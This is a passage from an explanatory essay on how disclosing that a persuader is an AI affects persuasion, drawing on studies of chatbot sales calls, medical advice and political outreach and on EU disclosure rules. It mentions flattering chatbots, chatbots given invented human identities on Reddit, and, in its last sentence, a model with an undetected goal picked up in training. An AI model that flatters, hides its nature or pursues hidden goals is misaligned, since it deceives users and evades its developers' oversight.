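That result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues planned to call a warning ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and for some outcomes they couldn't. For example, the strongest banner may have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by as much as 0.20 standard deviations. The experiment also had no group that talked to a less flattering chatbot, so it doesn't show how much the flattery influenced people, and therefore how much influence a warning could have removed.

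The campaign card may have worked better because it told people which opinion the chatbot would try to give them, whereas "may agree with you" leaves users to decide whether a reply is flattery. The stronger banners did make people less willing to use the chatbot again. That could matter more than their effect on a single conversation, because a persuader who relies on repeated contact loses influence when users stop coming back.

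### Sales calls

The largest reported drop in persuasiveness when people know the persuader is a machine comes from telephone sales. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that didn't disclose they were machines sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

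Undisclosed chatbots made as many sales as proficient workers, about four times as many as inexperienced workers, and about five times as many as disclosed chatbots. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although similar customers bought readily from the same kind of chatbot when they didn't know what it was.

In 2019, however, few people had spoken to a capable chatbot, and learning that a fluent caller was a machine may have been an unpleasant surprise. Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers who had used AI before, which suggests the penalty has probably shrunk since.

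A later experiment fits that guess. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied calls from an automated dispatcher to 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosing at the start that the dispatcher was a chatbot reduced the chance of a response by about 11%. Some versions of the chatbot also used the interjections and filler words of natural speech, which raised the response rate by over 5.6% and improved results even when the chatbot disclosed its identity. But the drivers already used the platform and were hearing about possible work, while Luo's customers were hearing a sales pitch. The difference between 80% and 11% may therefore have more to do with the purpose of the calls than with the time between the studies.

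### Medical advice, pictures and sympathy

Labels affect how people rate a message more clearly than they affect whether it changes their minds. In the first study in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice. They found it more empathetic and more reliable when they believed a human had written it than when they believed an AI had. Both differences were a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Advice labeled as coming from a human working with AI scored no better than advice labeled as coming from AI alone. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

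Lower ratings don't always mean less influence. In Ibrahim's experiment, the stronger warnings lowered trust but didn't clearly change what people concluded about their quarrel. Health may be an exception. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset the effect. Together with Ballot's result, this is some evidence that people discount a persuader they know is a machine when the subject is their health.

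Images are another exception. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it. The quality of an argument for paying college athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, so learning that an AI wrote it gives the reader less reason to reject it.

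Part of the value of sympathy lies in where it came from. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people generally found AI replies more supportive than human ones, but felt less heard if they believed that an AI had replied. When the replies were labeled accurately, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and by humans. Even so, when people can choose, they tend to choose human empathy, although they rate AI empathy higher (*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*).

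People's knowledge that an AI persuader is a machine therefore makes it harder for it to win their devotion. They can still become attached to it, as users of AI companions do, but they may need to value its replies enough to overlook that a machine wrote them.

### Trust without responsibility

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 162 studies and found that people rely on machines but are less generous to them. This helps explain why people would accept a machine's arguments but care less for its sympathy. The table gives the size of these gaps and several others. A negative number means people respond less strongly to the machine than to an equally capable human.

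| Response | Gap in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on the partner or taking risks | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Saying that they trust the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Acting morally towards the partner, or feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Holding the partner responsible for outcomes | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
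| Seeing the partner as able to act on purpose | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |

The widest gap is in how much people think their partner acts on purpose. That may be why some people assume a machine has no agenda until they read otherwise on something like the campaign card.

Some of these gaps may be smaller in practice than the averages suggest. In studies where people only imagined an interaction, they assigned machines 0.63 standard deviations less responsibility than humans. In live interactions the gap was 0.19 and not statistically significant, though only three studies measured it. The pattern was clearer for qualities such as rapport and empathy. Machines did much worse than humans on these in imagined interactions (−0.71) but no worse in live ones (0.08). People seem to expect to mind dealing with a machine more than they do. The reviewed studies were published between 2003 and 2024,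 so many of the machines were far less fluent than today's chatbots.

### Beliefs, purchases and the chance to hang up

The experiments look less contradictory when one compares what each measured and what participants were free to do.

| Experiment | What it measured | Could people easily leave? | Cost of being a known machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Opinion on a policy | No, they were paid to finish | None detected |
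| Boissin and colleagues | Confidence in a dubious belief | No, they were paid to finish | None detected |
| Ballot and colleagues | Confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | No, they were paid to finish | Nearly half the effect, probably an overestimate |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Opinion on a policy | Only after two rounds | None detected, but nearly everyone already knew |
| Luo and colleagues | Purchases | Yes | About 80% of sales |
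| Xu and colleagues | Responses to a call | Yes | About 11% of responses |

Whether a label has an effect depends partly on the outcome a study measured. People can weigh an argument without caring who made it, so a label needn't change what they believe. It may matter more when they buy a financial product, which means relying on the seller for a long time, or when they want to feel heard, which requires a listener. Lasting commitment to a leader is probably closer to these two cases than to an opinion on college sports. If so, the studies that find no label effect are a poor guide to whether a known machine could win followers. But no experiment has tested this, because all of these measured the result of one message or conversation.

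Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing later in the call that the caller was a machine reduced the loss of sales, presumably because customers had already heard the pitch and formed a view of the caller. Disclosure therefore protects people best at the start of the call, but a company that wants to sell has a reason to delay it as long as possible.

The most important difference between experiments and real campaigns may be that people are free to leave a real conversation. Suppose a campaign telephones 1,000 people. If it hides that the caller is a machine, 200 stay on the line, and their opinions move by 10 points on average. If it discloses this, only 100 stay, but their opinions also move by 10 points. An experiment that pays everyone to stay would show no effect of disclosure, even though disclosure would halve the campaign's influence.

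Nobody knows how large this loss is for modern chatbots. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card quit before the chat began, but anyone who left would have lost their payment. Luo's result held after the researchers accounted for hang-ups, so people hanging up doesn't fully explain it.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey experiment that asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. People were just as willing to talk to an AI chatbot as to a human campaigner. But they considered the AI outreach less acceptable, thought worse of the organisation behind it, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably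 to the AI, perhaps because it seemed less awkward. Since the contact was imagined and people appear to overestimate how much they mind machines, the survey can't replace an experiment with real calls.

An experiment on disclosure could follow the design that Gerber and Green used for canvassing. Researchers would tell a random half of the people contacted that the persuader is a machine, then later measure everyone's opinions, whether or not they replied. This would show the total effect of disclosure, whereas most current studies show only the effect on people who stay to listen.

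### What the EU's disclosure duty can do

Article 50 will probably do very little to reduce the influence of an assistant that people open themselves, because they already know it is a machine. It will do even less to reduce a chatbot's influence on users who are attached to it as a chatbot, or who trust it because they think software has no agenda.

The duty to disclose could achieve more where people would otherwise assume they were talking to a human, such as on the phone or in private messages. It gives them a chance to leave before the pitch starts, and it stops law-abiding companies from giving their chatbots invented human lives, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit. Ballot's result suggests that this disguise can make a chatbot more persuasive on some subjects. However, fraudsters can ignore the duty, and users struggle to spot concealed machines.

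Disclosure is a drawback when the persuasion is useful. Ballot's chatbot was talking people out of false beliefs about COVID-19, and a health service that told people they were talking to a chatbot would have to accept a smaller effect. Disclosure may still be worthwhile, because a health service caught passing off a chatbot as a trainee social worker would lose trust that it needs for other things.

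If lawmakers want to reduce AI persuasion itself, intent disclosure has much better evidence behind it. EU Regulation 2024/900 already requires something similar of political advertisers, who must identify their ads as political, name the sponsor, and explain how they used personal data to target people. It doesn't govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think its approach could be extended to them. They warn that the notices might lose their effect as people get used to them, and that a dishonest operator could misreport a chatbot's purpose, so they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

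Even with full disclosure, their chatbot moved opinion by 6.3 points in a short conversation. Disclosing intent also works only for intentions that somebody knows about. If a model had picked up a goal in training that its developer hadn't noticed, the developer could obey the law without listing that goal on the card.
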